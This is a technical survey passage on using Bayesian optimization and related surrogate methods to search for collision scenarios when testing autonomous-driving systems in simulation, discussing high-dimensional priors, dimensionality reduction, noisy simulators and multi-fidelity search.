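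Collision rates do not fall steadily as the number of dimensions increases. Hanselmann and colleagues explain that a second actor makes it more likely that an actor is close enough to hit the ego vehicle, while four actors are harder to keep on the road and away from each other. KING's collision rate falls from 86% to 79%, even though it has gradients for every parameter. Adding actors changes the traffic as well as the number of dimensions, so neither KING nor AdvSim isolates the effect of dimension. A cleaner experiment would keep one actor and vary only the number of time steps.

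### The old limit of about 20 parameters

Frazier's limit of 20 parameters was widely accepted for years. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple versions of the method did worse than random search with as few as ten parameters. AdvSim has perhaps 24 parameters, just above Frazier's limit, and KING's searches far exceed it.

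Hvarfner and colleagues challenged that view in 2024. They argued that the obstacle is the assumed complexity of the objective, meaning how many different shapes the prior makes plausible, and that short length scales made this complexity needlessly high. With their scaled prior, a fixed $\sigma_f^2$ and LogEI, a standard Gaussian process matched or beat specialised methods on most problems with 124 to 6,392 parameters. Four of their other tasks, with 12 to 32 parameters, are closer to AdvSim in size and include landing a simulated spacecraft and making a simulated robot hop. The new prior did at least as well as a conventional one on all four.

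Papenmeier and colleagues accept the results but explain them differently. To fit a length scale, software starts from a guess and follows the gradient of the likelihood. If the guess is short and there are many parameters, every correlation between tests is practically zero and stays there when the length scale grows slightly. The gradient therefore vanishes, and the length scale stays at the initial guess. The scaled prior helps partly because it pulls the length scale away from values where the gradient vanishes. Papenmeier and colleagues got similar performance without any prior by starting the fit at $\sqrt{D}/10$, where $D$ is the number of parameters, and adding candidates near the best tests.

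They also doubt that the model accurately represents the whole search space in the largest problems. Their evidence suggests that methods succeed with around 1,000 parameters by searching locally. They add that two popular benchmarks have a simple structure that rewards long length scales, so methods may do well because they suit the benchmarks.

The work by Doumont, Fan and colleagues strengthens that doubt. They replaced the flexible Gaussian process with a linear model, which can represent only a steady trend in each parameter. An ordinary linear model performs badly because its predictions and uncertainties both grow towards the edges of the space, so the search always tests there. They prevented this by mapping the parameters onto the surface of a sphere, and the linear model then matched the best methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 parameters. If a linear model is enough,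 success on these problems is weak evidence that Bayesian optimization can model a complicated objective with many parameters.

*BO-Arena*, by Doumont and colleagues, reran the leading methods under common conditions, with 20 repetitions each. It found that the standard method with the scaled prior gained nothing from sampling candidates near the best tests. This conflicts with the view of Papenmeier and colleagues, who consider such sampling important. The sampling probably didn't help because long length scales already give the acquisition function a slope that the optimizer can follow.

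The dispute is therefore mostly about why the method works on these problems. All four papers agree that a standard Gaussian process can make progress with far more than 20 parameters if its length scales suit the number of parameters, so the old limit came from particular settings as much as from the method itself.

KING's comparison, in which Bayesian optimization tied with random search, dates from 2022, before LogEI and the scaled prior. Until version 0.12, BoTorch's default prior favoured a length scale of about a third regardless of the number of parameters. With 160 parameters, that length scale gives two typical scenarios a correlation of about $10^{-52}$. If KING used similar settings for Bayesian optimization, the model could hardly have helped the search, and one would expect it to tie with random search. Rerunning the comparison with the newer settings would show how much of KING's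 advantage over Bayesian optimization remains.

Implementation details can change a result substantially. *BO-Arena* describes a published reimplementation of Hvarfner and colleagues' method that did noticeably worse than the original. Among other differences, its code checked 3 starting candidates for each query instead of 1,024.

### What carries over to 75 queries

The six non-driving problems in *BO-Arena* have 60 to 6,392 parameters. Most methods got 1,000 evaluations, over 13 times AdvSim's budget. They used 30 of these as initial tests and chose the other 970 with a model, compared with 55 chosen that way in AdvSim.

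Rover, the smallest of these problems, is the most similar to optimizing an actor's trajectory. The optimizer places 30 points on a plane to guide a vehicle from a start to a goal around fixed obstacles, with a penalty for hitting any of them. The points' 60 coordinates describe a path, as AdvSim's parameters do. But Rover's obstacles don't move, whereas a driving system plans a new path each time the actor's trajectory changes, and that plan can switch abruptly from braking to changing lanes.

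On three artificial functions with 100 parameters each, Doumont and colleagues found that a different method was clearly best on each. A tester therefore cannot assume that the best method for robot control or engineering design will also be the best at finding collisions.

A tester with 24 parameters can use the improved settings, a scaled length-scale prior and LogEI, within the same 75 queries because they require no extra simulations. The four tasks with 12 to 32 parameters give some reason to expect an improvement, though a smooth prior may suit those tasks better than it suits collisions.

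Whatever the settings, 75 scores give a model limited information. A linear trend in 24 parameters has 25 unknown coefficients, which 75 tests can estimate if the scores are not too noisy. With five vehicles, a linear trend has 121 coefficients, more than the number of tests, and in KING's smallest search it has 161. Even with 24 parameters, a model that adds curvature and every pairwise interaction has 325 coefficients.

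A Gaussian process has no more data than this, although it does not estimate these coefficients one by one. With 75 queries and 24 parameters, it could plausibly learn that slower starting speeds tend to cause more collisions. It is much less likely to learn that a late lane change is dangerous only when the car also brakes hard, unless some queries combine the two.

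## What helps when a trajectory has too many parameters?

A tester who cannot run more queries can make the search easier by describing the motion with fewer numbers, assuming that the objective has a simple structure, or replacing the Gaussian process with another surrogate. Each choice rules out some possibilities, and its assumptions may not hold for collisions.

### Searching over goals instead of movements

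In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) searched over another driver's destination, which takes only two numbers to specify, and used a learned traffic simulator, ProSim, to generate the driver's trajectory. ProSim first turns the map, the starting positions and the goals into a compact code for each actor's behaviour. At every step, it combines that code with everyone's current position to produce the actor's next move. The planner under test drives the ego vehicle, so the ego vehicle and the other actors react to each other throughout the simulation.

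The planner repeatedly computes the actions that would reach its goal fastest without a collision. It assumes every other car will follow the centre of its lane at a constant speed. In each test it had to move one lane to the right on a motorway with one other car nearby. For each of three starting positions of that car, Mondelli and colleagues ran 75 simulations with goals chosen by Bayesian optimization. They used a Matérn kernel, an upper confidence bound and no initial batch, and the objective rewarded a small minimum distance between the two cars. For comparison, they ran 75 simulations with goals from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly.

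| Other car starts | Runs with a collision, Sobol (%) | Runs with a collision, Bayesian optimization (%) | Mean closest distance, Sobol (m) | Mean closest distance, Bayesian optimization (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0 | 16 | 2.72 | 1.91 |
| Ahead and to the right | 12 | 35 | 3.01 | 1.84 |
| Behind | 3 | 21 | 4.22 | 1.98 |

These collision rates are not comparable with AdvSim's. AdvSim reports the share of scenes in which a search ended in a collision, while these rates are the share of runs within one scene that ended in a collision. A search that has found a failing goal will test more goals close to it, which can raise the rate within that scene. By AdvSim's measure, Bayesian optimization succeeded in all three scenes and Sobol sampling in two.

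The scene with the car ahead is therefore the best evidence for the method. The search produced about 12 collisions, while 75 goals spread evenly by a Sobol sequence produced none. If those 75 goals had been drawn at random, the lack of collisions would suggest that goals leading to a collision fill less than about 4% of the permitted area. But Mondelli and colleagues report only one search per scene, so we don't know how reliably another search would find such goals.

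When the other car started ahead, or ahead and to the right, the failures came from that car braking while the planner was changing lanes. When it started behind, it overtook and moved into the right-hand lane first. Both patterns break the planner's assumption that other cars keep a constant speed and stay in their lane. An engineer who knew about this assumption might have guessed both patterns, but a tester with black-box access would not know about it.

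Each additional actor adds only two numbers, so five actors would need 10 instead of AdvSim's 120. However, Mondelli and colleagues tested only one other car. They also note that a goal position cannot represent a driver who is drunk, distracted or panicking, and that a simulator trained on recorded traffic is good at likely behaviour but poor at the unusual behaviour that causes a significant share of accidents. They suggest combining it with behaviour models that do not depend on recorded traffic.

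### The same idea for vehicle shapes

*Adv3D* (2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, shortens the description of a vehicle's shape instead of its motion. It stores each shape as a grid of a million distances to the vehicle's surface. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of values that vary most across a set of examples, reduces the grid to three numbers. Two more numbers scale the width and length.

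In closed-loop tests on 100 motorway recordings, Adv3D changed the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead, using 100 queries per search. The average precision of one system's detection module fell from 88.2 to 80.1, and the ego vehicle's sideways acceleration rose from 0.194 to 0.265 metres per second squared. In a comparison of search methods that appears to use a single scene, Bayesian optimization lowered precision from 98.7 to 50.3 with 100 queries, while random search lowered it to 52.4 with 500. The difference in precision is small, but each query takes about 12 GPU-minutes, so using fewer queries saved 79 GPU-hours.

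The Waabi researchers also tried moving the 252 corner points of a vehicle's surface separately, which takes 756 numbers. Letting each coordinate move by up to 20 centimetres did not change precision. This approach matched the five-number search only when the points could move by up to a metre, and the resulting shapes no longer looked like vehicles. The researchers attribute this to the number of dimensions. The size of the permitted change may matter too, because the five-number description could lengthen a 4.5-metre car by 1.35 metres.

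Using few parameters does not guarantee that the model can learn much. Adv3D used a length scale of 0.1 for parameters ranging from 0 to 1. With its kernel, two typical shapes have a correlation of about $10^{-11}$, even with only five parameters. This may be why Bayesian optimization ended only slightly ahead of random search.

Using more than three components made the shapes more detailed but less realistic, because the extra components mostly captured quirks of individual vehicles.

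### Failures that the description leaves out

Suppose the ego vehicle and a car in the next lane both travel at 15 metres per second, with the car 10 metres ahead. As in the two-number cut-in described earlier, only the starting time and the braking vary. The driving system takes half a second to respond and can then brake as hard as the car. In the worst case, the ego vehicle travels 7.5 metres before it starts braking and stops 2.5 metres behind the car, so the system passes every cut-in that the two numbers can describe.

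Now suppose the other car begins to move over, drifts back, and changes lanes a second later. If the forecasting module treats the first attempt as abandoned, the driving system may take a second to respond when the other car brakes. The ego vehicle then travels 15 metres before braking, which is more than the gap, and hits the other car.

No choice of starting time and braking produces this motion, so the search cannot find the crash. After 75 queries, the Gaussian process may be almost certain that the whole rectangle is safe, and it would be right. But its uncertainty covers only the cut-ins in the rectangle. If $g$ turns a short description $z$ into a full motion that the tester permits, then

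$$\max_{z\in Z} J(g(z)) \le \max_{\delta\in\Delta} J(\delta),$$

where $Z$ is the set of short descriptions. More queries cannot close a gap between the two sides. A third number for the length of the hesitation could bring this crash within reach.

Fixing the starting positions can hide failures in the same way. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, found that the ego vehicle never moves in 20% of the recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In 30% of the first frames, no other road user is within 10 metres. Most methods start from a recorded scene and change the motion of the nearest vehicle, so they rarely explore conflicts with a vehicle that starts far away.

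Wu and colleagues instead kept the driving policies unchanged and trained a generative model to choose where an added road user starts and where it is heading. Collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault became substantially more common. The method uses reinforcement learning with many simulated runs, so it doesn't show that Bayesian optimization could search the larger space with 75 queries.

### Adding up separate effects

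A tester can keep all 24 numbers and assume that small groups of them affect the score separately. Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2015), in *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models*, write the objective as

$$J(\delta)=J_1(\delta^{(1)})+J_2(\delta^{(2)})+\dots+J_M(\delta^{(M)}),$$

where the groups $\delta^{(j)}$ do not overlap. Each part has its own Gaussian process, and the kernel for the whole objective is the sum of the kernels for the parts. For AdvSim, one group could hold the four starting values, and each of the ten time steps could have a group with its acceleration and its change in curvature. With a length scale of 0.5, two random tests have a typical correlation of 0.51 within a group of two, compared with 0.0003 across all 24 numbers. The acquisition function also splits into parts, so the computer can optimize each group separately.

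Kandasamy and colleagues found that the additive method beat ordinary Bayesian optimization on artificial functions, an astrophysics simulator and a face-detection problem, even in some cases where the objective was not additive. With few tests, a simple but slightly wrong model can predict better than a flexible one. They also derived a regret bound that grows only linearly with the number of dimensions, but a later footnote reports a bug in that analysis.

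For a trajectory, the assumption means that the effect of braking at 2 seconds does not depend on where the car is by then. Collisions usually do depend on such combinations of action and position. Suppose the ego vehicle draws level with a car after 4 seconds, and the car's lane change starts at 0 or 2 seconds and takes 2 or 4 seconds. The score is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

| Start (s) | Duration (s) | Car enters the lane | True score | Additive prediction |
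|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Ahead of the ego vehicle | 0 | tested |
| 0 | 4 | Into the ego vehicle | 1 | tested |
| 2 | 4 | Behind the ego vehicle | 0 | tested |
| 2 | 2 | Into the ego vehicle | 1 | −1 |

If start and duration are in separate groups, the three tests fix the prediction for the fourth cut-in at $0+0-1=-1$. The fourth cut-in is a crash, but the model predicts that it is the safest of the four and, without noise, assigns it zero uncertainty. An upper confidence bound based on that uncertainty would give no reason to test it. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends additive models for small budgets but warns that nobody knows how much this false certainty limits the search.

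Putting start and duration in the same group would solve the problem here, but the tester has to know which parameters belong together. *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Additive Models with Overlapping Groups* (2018) lets a parameter belong to several groups, so the model can represent more kinds of objective. Learning the groups from the scores is still very difficult, and 75 queries provide few scores to learn from.

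Grouping the numbers by actor seems more natural when several vehicles move. It would still miss a crash in which one car brakes while another blocks the ego vehicle's escape lane, and each group would still have 24 numbers.

### Searching along a few directions

The score may depend on only a few combinations of the 24 numbers. On a straight road with half-second steps, for example, the accelerations shift the car's position after five seconds by

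$$2.375\,a_0+2.125\,a_1+\dots+0.125\,a_9$$

metres. If only this position mattered, the ten accelerations would amount to a single parameter.

*Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013) introduced REMBO, which can be used without knowing in advance which combinations of parameters matter. It draws a random matrix $\mathbf{A}$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, where $D$ is the number of trajectory parameters and $d$ is much smaller. It then searches over a list $z$ of $d$ numbers and tests the perturbation $\delta=\mathbf{A}z$. The method can handle billions of parameters if only a few directions in the parameter space affect the objective.

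A trajectory score meets this condition only roughly. Two cars can reach the same position after five seconds, one by braking early and the other late, and the planner may respond to them differently. Kandasamy and colleagues found that subspace methods did poorly on real applications that did not meet the condition.

The limits on each number cause another problem, because $\mathbf{A}z$ often falls outside them. If the entries of $\mathbf{A}$ are standard normal, $z$ is $(1,1,1,1)$, and each of the 24 numbers must lie between −1 and 1, then on average about 15 of them will fall outside their limits. If the software moves them back to the nearest limit, the car alternates between full braking and full acceleration. *Adaptive Linear Embedding for Nonstationary High-Dimensional Optimization* (2025) attributes REMBO's low efficiency to distortion by the mapping and too much exploration at the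 boundaries.

A random subspace may also miss the important directions. Searching several subspaces reduces this risk, but dividing AdvSim's 75 queries among five would leave only 15 for each. Learning the directions from recorded trajectories, as Adv3D does with shapes, takes no queries, but the directions in which ordinary traffic varies most may not be the ones that make a driving system fail.

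### Searching near the best test

Trust-region methods give up modelling the whole space and concentrate on a box around the best test so far. Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, introduced the best-known version, TuRBO. The side of the box in parameter $i$ is

$$L_i=\frac{\ell_i\,L}{\left(\prod_{j=1}^{D}\ell_j\right)^{1/D}},$$

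which makes the box longer in parameters that change the score slowly and keeps its volume at $L^D$. After several improvements in a row, TuRBO doubles $L$, and after several queries in a row without improvement, it halves $L$. Once the box becomes too small, TuRBO starts a new one elsewhere. It can also run several boxes at once and give more queries to the promising ones.

Tests within a small box are close enough together that the result of one helps predict the results of others. With 24 parameters and a length scale of 0.5, shrinking each side of the box to a quarter of the parameter's range raises the typical correlation between two tests from 0.0003 to 0.61. Each box also has its own model, which helps when the score is flat in one region and steep in another. The search can succeed only if the score rises gradually from a near miss to a crash. If the crash requires several changes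 at once and each change alone makes the scenario safer, the search will move away from it.

TuRBO needs many queries to shrink its box. If it halves the box after 24 queries in a row without improvement, one for each parameter, shrinking it to a quarter of its full size takes at least 48 queries. AdvSim has only 55 left after its initial batch. Eriksson and colleagues used far larger budgets, such as 20,000 evaluations on the 60-parameter Rover problem, where TuRBO overtook the other methods after a few thousand.

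Restarting in a new box can also lead the search back to regions with similar local optima. *Memory-Guided Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization (MG-TuRBO) for High Dimensions* (2026) describes this problem in the calibration of traffic simulations, and its version of TuRBO takes earlier regions into account when choosing where to restart.

More recent evidence suggests that trust regions may be unnecessary. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont and colleagues found that adding them to a standard Gaussian process with scaled length scales and LogEI did not improve performance on any problem they tried. A tester with 75 queries should probably try that setup without trust regions before TuRBO.

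### Random forests and 461 numbers

Testers can also change the type of surrogate. Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compared six types of surrogate before choosing one for a search that mixes simulations needing little compute with ones needing more. Their scenarios in the MetaDrive simulator use 461 numbers to describe a road layout and up to 40 other vehicles. The numbers for the vehicles give their starting positions, sizes and other attributes, but not their step-by-step motion.

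They ran 1,000 scenarios at four simulator frame rates and trained each surrogate to predict the resulting driving score, which ranges from 0 to 1. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Surrogate | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.60 |
| Ridge regression | 0.40 |
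| Elastic net | 0.08 |
| Lasso | 0.04 |
| Gaussian process | −20.7 |

The result for the Gaussian process reflects its settings more than the method. Osikowicz and colleagues used the defaults of scikit-learn, a Python library, for every surrogate. For a Gaussian process, those defaults fix the length scale at 1 and the prior mean at 0. If positions are in metres, moving one vehicle by 10 metres reduces the correlation between two scenarios to $e^{-50}$, and the model predicts almost exactly 0 for any new scenario. Predicting 0 every time gives an $R^2$ of $-\mu^2/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which are plausible for this score, would give −20.7.

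The encoding also suits trees better than it suits a distance-based kernel. It represents types of road block as integers, so the kernel treats type 1 as closer to type 2 than to type 5, although the order is arbitrary. It fills the entries for absent vehicles with −1, which the kernel treats as an ordinary value. A tree can separate these cases with a few yes-or-no splits. Scaled inputs, fitted length scales and a kernel for categories might have changed the ranking, so the comparison does not show that a tuned Gaussian process would do worse than trees.

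The forest's score may be too high as well. Osikowicz and colleagues divided the 4,000 results at random into training and test sets. The frame rate made little difference to 92.5% of scenarios, so unless they kept all four runs of each scenario in the same set, nearly every test result had a close copy in the training data. Each surrogate also learned from about 3,600 results, 48 times AdvSim's budget.

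A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees, each normally trained on a different random resample of the data. Osikowicz and colleagues used 100 trees, taking the average of their predictions as the predicted score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. If 80 trees predict 0.2 and 20 predict 0.9, the mean is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.28. These two figures can replace a Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation in an upper confidence bound.

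This uncertainty does not grow with distance from the tests. In the earlier example, a cut-in at 0.2 scored 0 and one at 0.6 scored 1. Each tree is trained on two results drawn with replacement, so on average half the trees get both cut-ins, a quarter get only the first, and a quarter get only the second. Trees with both split the range at 0.4. For any cut-in after 0.4, three quarters of the trees therefore predict 1 and the rest predict 0. The forest gives a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43 at both 0.7 and 1.0, whereas the Gaussian process was about twice as uncertain at 1.0 as at 0.7. A forest can handle mixed and padded inputs, but with few tests it gives the tester little reason to explore the far end of the range.

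### Predicting the run instead of the score

SAMOTA (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) tests driving systems using Kriging (another name for Gaussian process prediction), polynomials and radial basis functions as surrogates. Radial basis functions build a prediction from bumps around chosen points. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these surrogates and two other neural networks with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a situation develops from one moment to the next.

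DreamTest trains its world model on the step-by-step log from the tested agent's training. Given a new test configuration, the model predicts the agent's first action, the resulting situation, the next action, and so on until the run ends. At each step, it also estimates the chance that the run ends there and the chance that the run has failed. To score the configuration, DreamTest weights each step's failure estimate by the chance that the run ends at that step, adds up the results, and averages the totals over several predicted runs. If a run has a 30% chance of ending early with a failure estimate of 0.9, and otherwise reaches the time limit with an estimate of 0.1, it scores 0.34.

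Xu and colleagues tuned every surrogate with the same number of trials, so the comparison is fairer to Gaussian processes than the one in MetaDrive. In the table, ranking quality is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every failure ranks above every pass and equals the failure rate if the order is random. The last two columns show how many new failures Xu and colleagues found by simulating the 50 candidates, out of 3,000, that ten models of each type together ranked highest.

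| Task | Numbers per test | Failure rate (%) | Ranking quality, Kriging | Ranking quality, DreamTest | New failures, Kriging | New failures, DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 24 | 1.4 | 0.048 | 0.120 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Driving round a track | 24 | 12.8 | 0.247 | 0.422 | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 47 | 6.6 | 0.148 | 0.198 | 7.6 | 21.5 |

Much of the advantage on the track comes from the imagined runs. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained network but predicted failure directly from the configuration, ranking quality on the track, measured against the outcomes in the training log, fell from 0.393 to 0.177. It barely changed for the robot, probably because the robot's starting pose largely determines whether it falls. Whether a cut-in ends in a crash also depends on a long series of reactions, so there is some reason to expect imagined runs to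 help in traffic.

However, none of the three tasks includes another moving road user. The parking configuration lists parked cars, and the track configuration describes the shape of the road. The model also reproduced the agent's actions least accurately on the track, where the agent steers from camera images, so a driving system that takes raw lidar data could be even harder to imitate.

DreamTest also needs far more data than a search with 75 queries provides. Its logs contain more than 5,000 runs for each of the two driving tasks, with observations and actions at every step. A developer who trained the agent by reinforcement learning already has such a log, but an outside tester with black-box access would have to produce one by running the system thousands of times.

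## How far does a limited number of simulations go?

A search of 75 queries covers one scene and one version of the driving system. The surrogate learns only from that scene's scores, and a software update can change any of them. A tester with many scenes therefore needs to run a separate search for each one and repeat them all after each update.

AdvSim could run 30,675 queries over 409 scenes because each query took about three seconds, for a total of 25 GPU-hours. The same number of queries would take one machine 10 days at the 28 seconds per query that Sorokin and colleagues needed for a merging car, and 114 days at the 320 seconds of their motorway test. After an update, the tester can rerun the worst scenario from each scene in about three hours at 28 seconds per run. This shows whether the old failures remain, but it's a poor way to find new ones, since AdvSim's scenarios usually worked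 best against the system they were made for.

In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used an even smaller budget of 20 scenarios, as many as AdvSim uses before it starts choosing them with its model. They sorted US crash reports into 20 clusters and had a language model write one scenario for each. They point out that search methods assume a fixed template, such as a cut-in on a straight road. Each additional template needs its own share of the budget.

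### Repeating noisy runs

Running the same scenario twice can give different results. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard scenarios ten times each in CARLA with a strong research driving system. The number of safety violations varied between runs in 96 of the scenarios (43.6%). In one run of a cut-in scenario on a three-lane motorway, the other car pulled ahead before cutting in, and the crash permanently stopped the ego vehicle. In another run, the other car stayed behind until the cut-in, and the ego vehicle recovered from a milder collision. Most of the variation began while the simulator was setting up the scene, before the driving system had done anything.

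Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found notable variation in the scores of 4% to 68% of tests, depending on which of five set-ups they used. They also found that random search revealed between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up, when it ran each candidate several times and kept the worst score than when it ran each candidate once. Part of that gain is automatic, because the worst of several runs can never be safer than the first. The reruns also count towards the limited number of simulations.

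A tester with 75 queries who runs every scenario five times can test only 15 different scenarios. It usually takes fewer simulations to run each candidate once, let the noise term in the Gaussian process account for some of the variation, and repeat only the highest-scoring candidates at the end. These repeats are needed because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If 75 scenarios were equally dangerous and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest score would on average be about 1.2 above the true value.

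A single run can also miss a failure. If a cut-in causes a crash in 30% of runs, a single run will show no crash 70% of the time, and five runs will all show no crash 17% of the time.

### How many initial tests

Published searches use different shares of their budgets for initial tests. AdvSim used 20 of its 75 queries (27%), Osikowicz and colleagues used 10% of their computing budget, and Mondelli and colleagues ran no initial tests, using the model to select tests from the start. The rule of thumb of two to five tests per parameter would give 48 to 120 initial tests for 24 parameters, which could use up AdvSim's whole budget.

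There is little evidence on how the share of the simulation budget spent on initial tests affects the search. Osikowicz and colleagues tried 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% in MFBO-Drive, their search over driving scenarios, and found no significant difference in the final result. Over its whole course, the search was 7.7% less cost-effective at 20% than at 10%, but this difference was not significant either. They attribute this to the model rating most candidates about equally when it has little data, which makes its first choices close to random anyway. The same should hold for a Gaussian process with short length scales and many parameters. With long length scales, even a few initial tests can reveal a broad trend, and their number may matter more.

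### Choosing a fidelity for each run

The tester can also fit more tests into the same computing time by running some at lower *fidelity*, a simulation setting that takes less computing but reproduces the most accurate setting less closely. MFBO-Drive varies fidelity through the frame rate, the number of times per simulated second that the simulator updates the world. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 0.25 metres between updates at 60 frames per second but 1.5 metres at 10, so a simulator may handle a narrow miss differently at the lower rate. Computing time in the MetaDrive simulator is proportional to the frame rate, so runs at 10, 20, 30 and 60 frames per second take 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of time.

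A single surrogate covers all four settings. Its inputs are the scenario $x$ and the fidelity $a$, and its output $\mu(x,a)$ is the predicted driving score. The score is the share of the route completed times the share of time spent in the correct lane, multiplied by 0.60 for each collision with another vehicle and by 0.65 for each collision with a pavement. For example, a run that completes half the route, stays in the correct lane throughout and hits one car scores 0.30. Lower scores mean worse driving, so the search minimizes the score.

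After some initial tests at random fidelities, each round has four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far, whatever their fidelity.
2. Choose the scenario $x'$ that the acquisition function rates highest, using predictions for the highest fidelity $a^{*}$.
3. Choose the fidelity $a'$ at which to run it.
4. Run the scenario, record the score and subtract the cost from the budget.

The rule for the third step is

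$$a'=\begin{cases}a^{*} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon,\\[2pt] \min\{a:\ |\mu(x',a)-\mu(x',a^{*})|<e_{\max}\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the surrogate predicts scores of 0.48 at 10 frames per second, 0.37 at 20 and 0.35 at 60, and the permitted error $e_{\max}$ is 0.05. The score at 10 differs from the score at 60 by 0.13, which is more than the permitted error, but the score at 20 differs by only 0.02. The tester therefore runs the scenario at 20 frames per second, which uses 2 units instead of the 6 needed at 60.

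The first line of the rule forces a share $\varepsilon$ of the runs to full fidelity, because the surrogate cannot estimate its error without them. MFBO-Drive's surrogate is a random forest, and the frame rate is one of its 462 inputs. If no tree has split on the frame rate, the forest predicts the same score at every setting and the estimated error is zero. The tester then always runs the lowest-fidelity setting and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Osikowicz and colleagues saw this overuse of low-fidelity runs in preliminary tests and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1.

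Forced runs are practical at that rate. If the other 90% of runs were at 10 frames per second, the average run would use 1.5 units of computation, a quarter of what a full-fidelity run uses. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 made the search 22% less efficient. Dropping the forced runs made it 8% more efficient, although a few searches became unstable. These changes made no significant difference to the final result, so the case for forced runs rests more on reasoning than on measured gains. The initial tests already include some full-fidelity runs, which may be why the search often worked without more.

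### What MFBO-Drive gained

Osikowicz and colleagues generated a pool of 100,000 scenarios and ran each one once at full fidelity, so they could measure how close each search came to the worst possible case. Each search had 600 units, enough for 100 full-fidelity runs. They compared MFBO-Drive with random search and with ordinary Bayesian optimization using the same forest. Both of these alternatives ran scenarios only at full fidelity. They repeated each search 50 times.

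The main measure is the gap between the score of the best scenario found so far and the lowest score in the pool, added up over the whole budget. On this measure, MFBO-Drive did 36.7% better than random search and 16.8% better than the single-fidelity search. It was still significantly ahead of random search at the end. It was significantly ahead of the single-fidelity search after 100 units, but not at 200 or any later check, including the end.

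Much of that early lead probably comes from the initial stage. In that stage, 60 units allowed 10 full-fidelity runs in the single-fidelity search and about 20 runs at mixed frame rates in MFBO-Drive. After 100 units, the single-fidelity search had made about 17 runs, about seven of them chosen by its model. Lower fidelity therefore helped most when there was very little computing time. A tester with all 600 units would have done about as well without it.

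The approach depends on runs that take less computation still being informative. In the earlier surrogate comparison, moving from one frame rate to the next changed the driving score by less than 0.05 in 92.5% of the random scenarios. But the other 7.5% matter most in a search for failures if dangerous scenarios are common among them, and Osikowicz and colleagues found no feature of the road or traffic that distinguished this 7.5% from the rest. Small changes can also add up over the three steps from 10 to 60 frames per second.

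MetaDrive also repeats its results unusually well. When Osikowicz and colleagues reran 9,729 scenarios at full fidelity, only 1.52% gave a different score. In a simulator as variable as CARLA was in the tests above, a difference between a low-fidelity run and a full-fidelity one could be noise, and the surrogate would need many more runs to distinguish the effect of fidelity from that noise.

The driving system was also simple. It is a small neural network that comes with MetaDrive and takes simplified sensor readings, without separate detection and forecasting modules. A lower frame rate might affect a full lidar-based system more, for example because a tracking module would have fewer frames from which to estimate another car's speed. Fewer of the runs at a lower frame rate might then be trustworthy.

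The experiment needed a fast simulator because of its scale. More than 300,000 runs took a little over 300 hours of computing, or about four seconds each. Osikowicz and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluation with runs of a minute each would take 160 days. Lowering the fidelity could save more time on a slower simulator, but only if it greatly shortens the total time per run, including the restart. If restarting the simulator took 20 seconds, and the run itself took 60 seconds at full fidelity and 10 at the lowest, the lowest-fidelity run would be 2.7 times as fast overall, rather than the six times it would be without the restart.

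Although Osikowicz and colleagues say that no earlier study had applied multi-fidelity optimization to driving scenarios, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, had already done so for motorway driving, merging and a roundabout. They used Gaussian processes and related each simulator to the next more accurate one by

$$J_{\text{high}}(x)=\eta\,J_{\text{low}}(x)+g(x),$$

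where $\eta$ is a constant and $g$ is a second Gaussian process for whatever the cheaper simulator gets wrong. Each round chose the scenario and simulator together, by the expected information about the worst case per unit of cost. In the three driving tasks, the cost per genuine failure fell by between 2.7% and 70% compared with a search at full fidelity. Over the same number of runs, however, the full-fidelity search found more genuine failures in all three. Some failures in the cheaper simulators were false, so a tester must also keep part of the budget for checking them. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) mixes fidelities too, with the further aim of estimating how often failures occur.

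### Switching between two simulators

Sorokin and colleagues' SimFusion method switches between two separate simulators rather than two settings of one. For Autoware Mini, a full driving system, it pairs CARLA with the faster, sensor-free simulator described earlier. For FrenetiX, a motorway planner, it pairs BeamNG, which models vehicle physics in detail, with the two-dimensional CommonRoad. SimFusion searches with a genetic algorithm, so its results are limited evidence about Bayesian optimization, but a tester could use the same switching rule with either search method.

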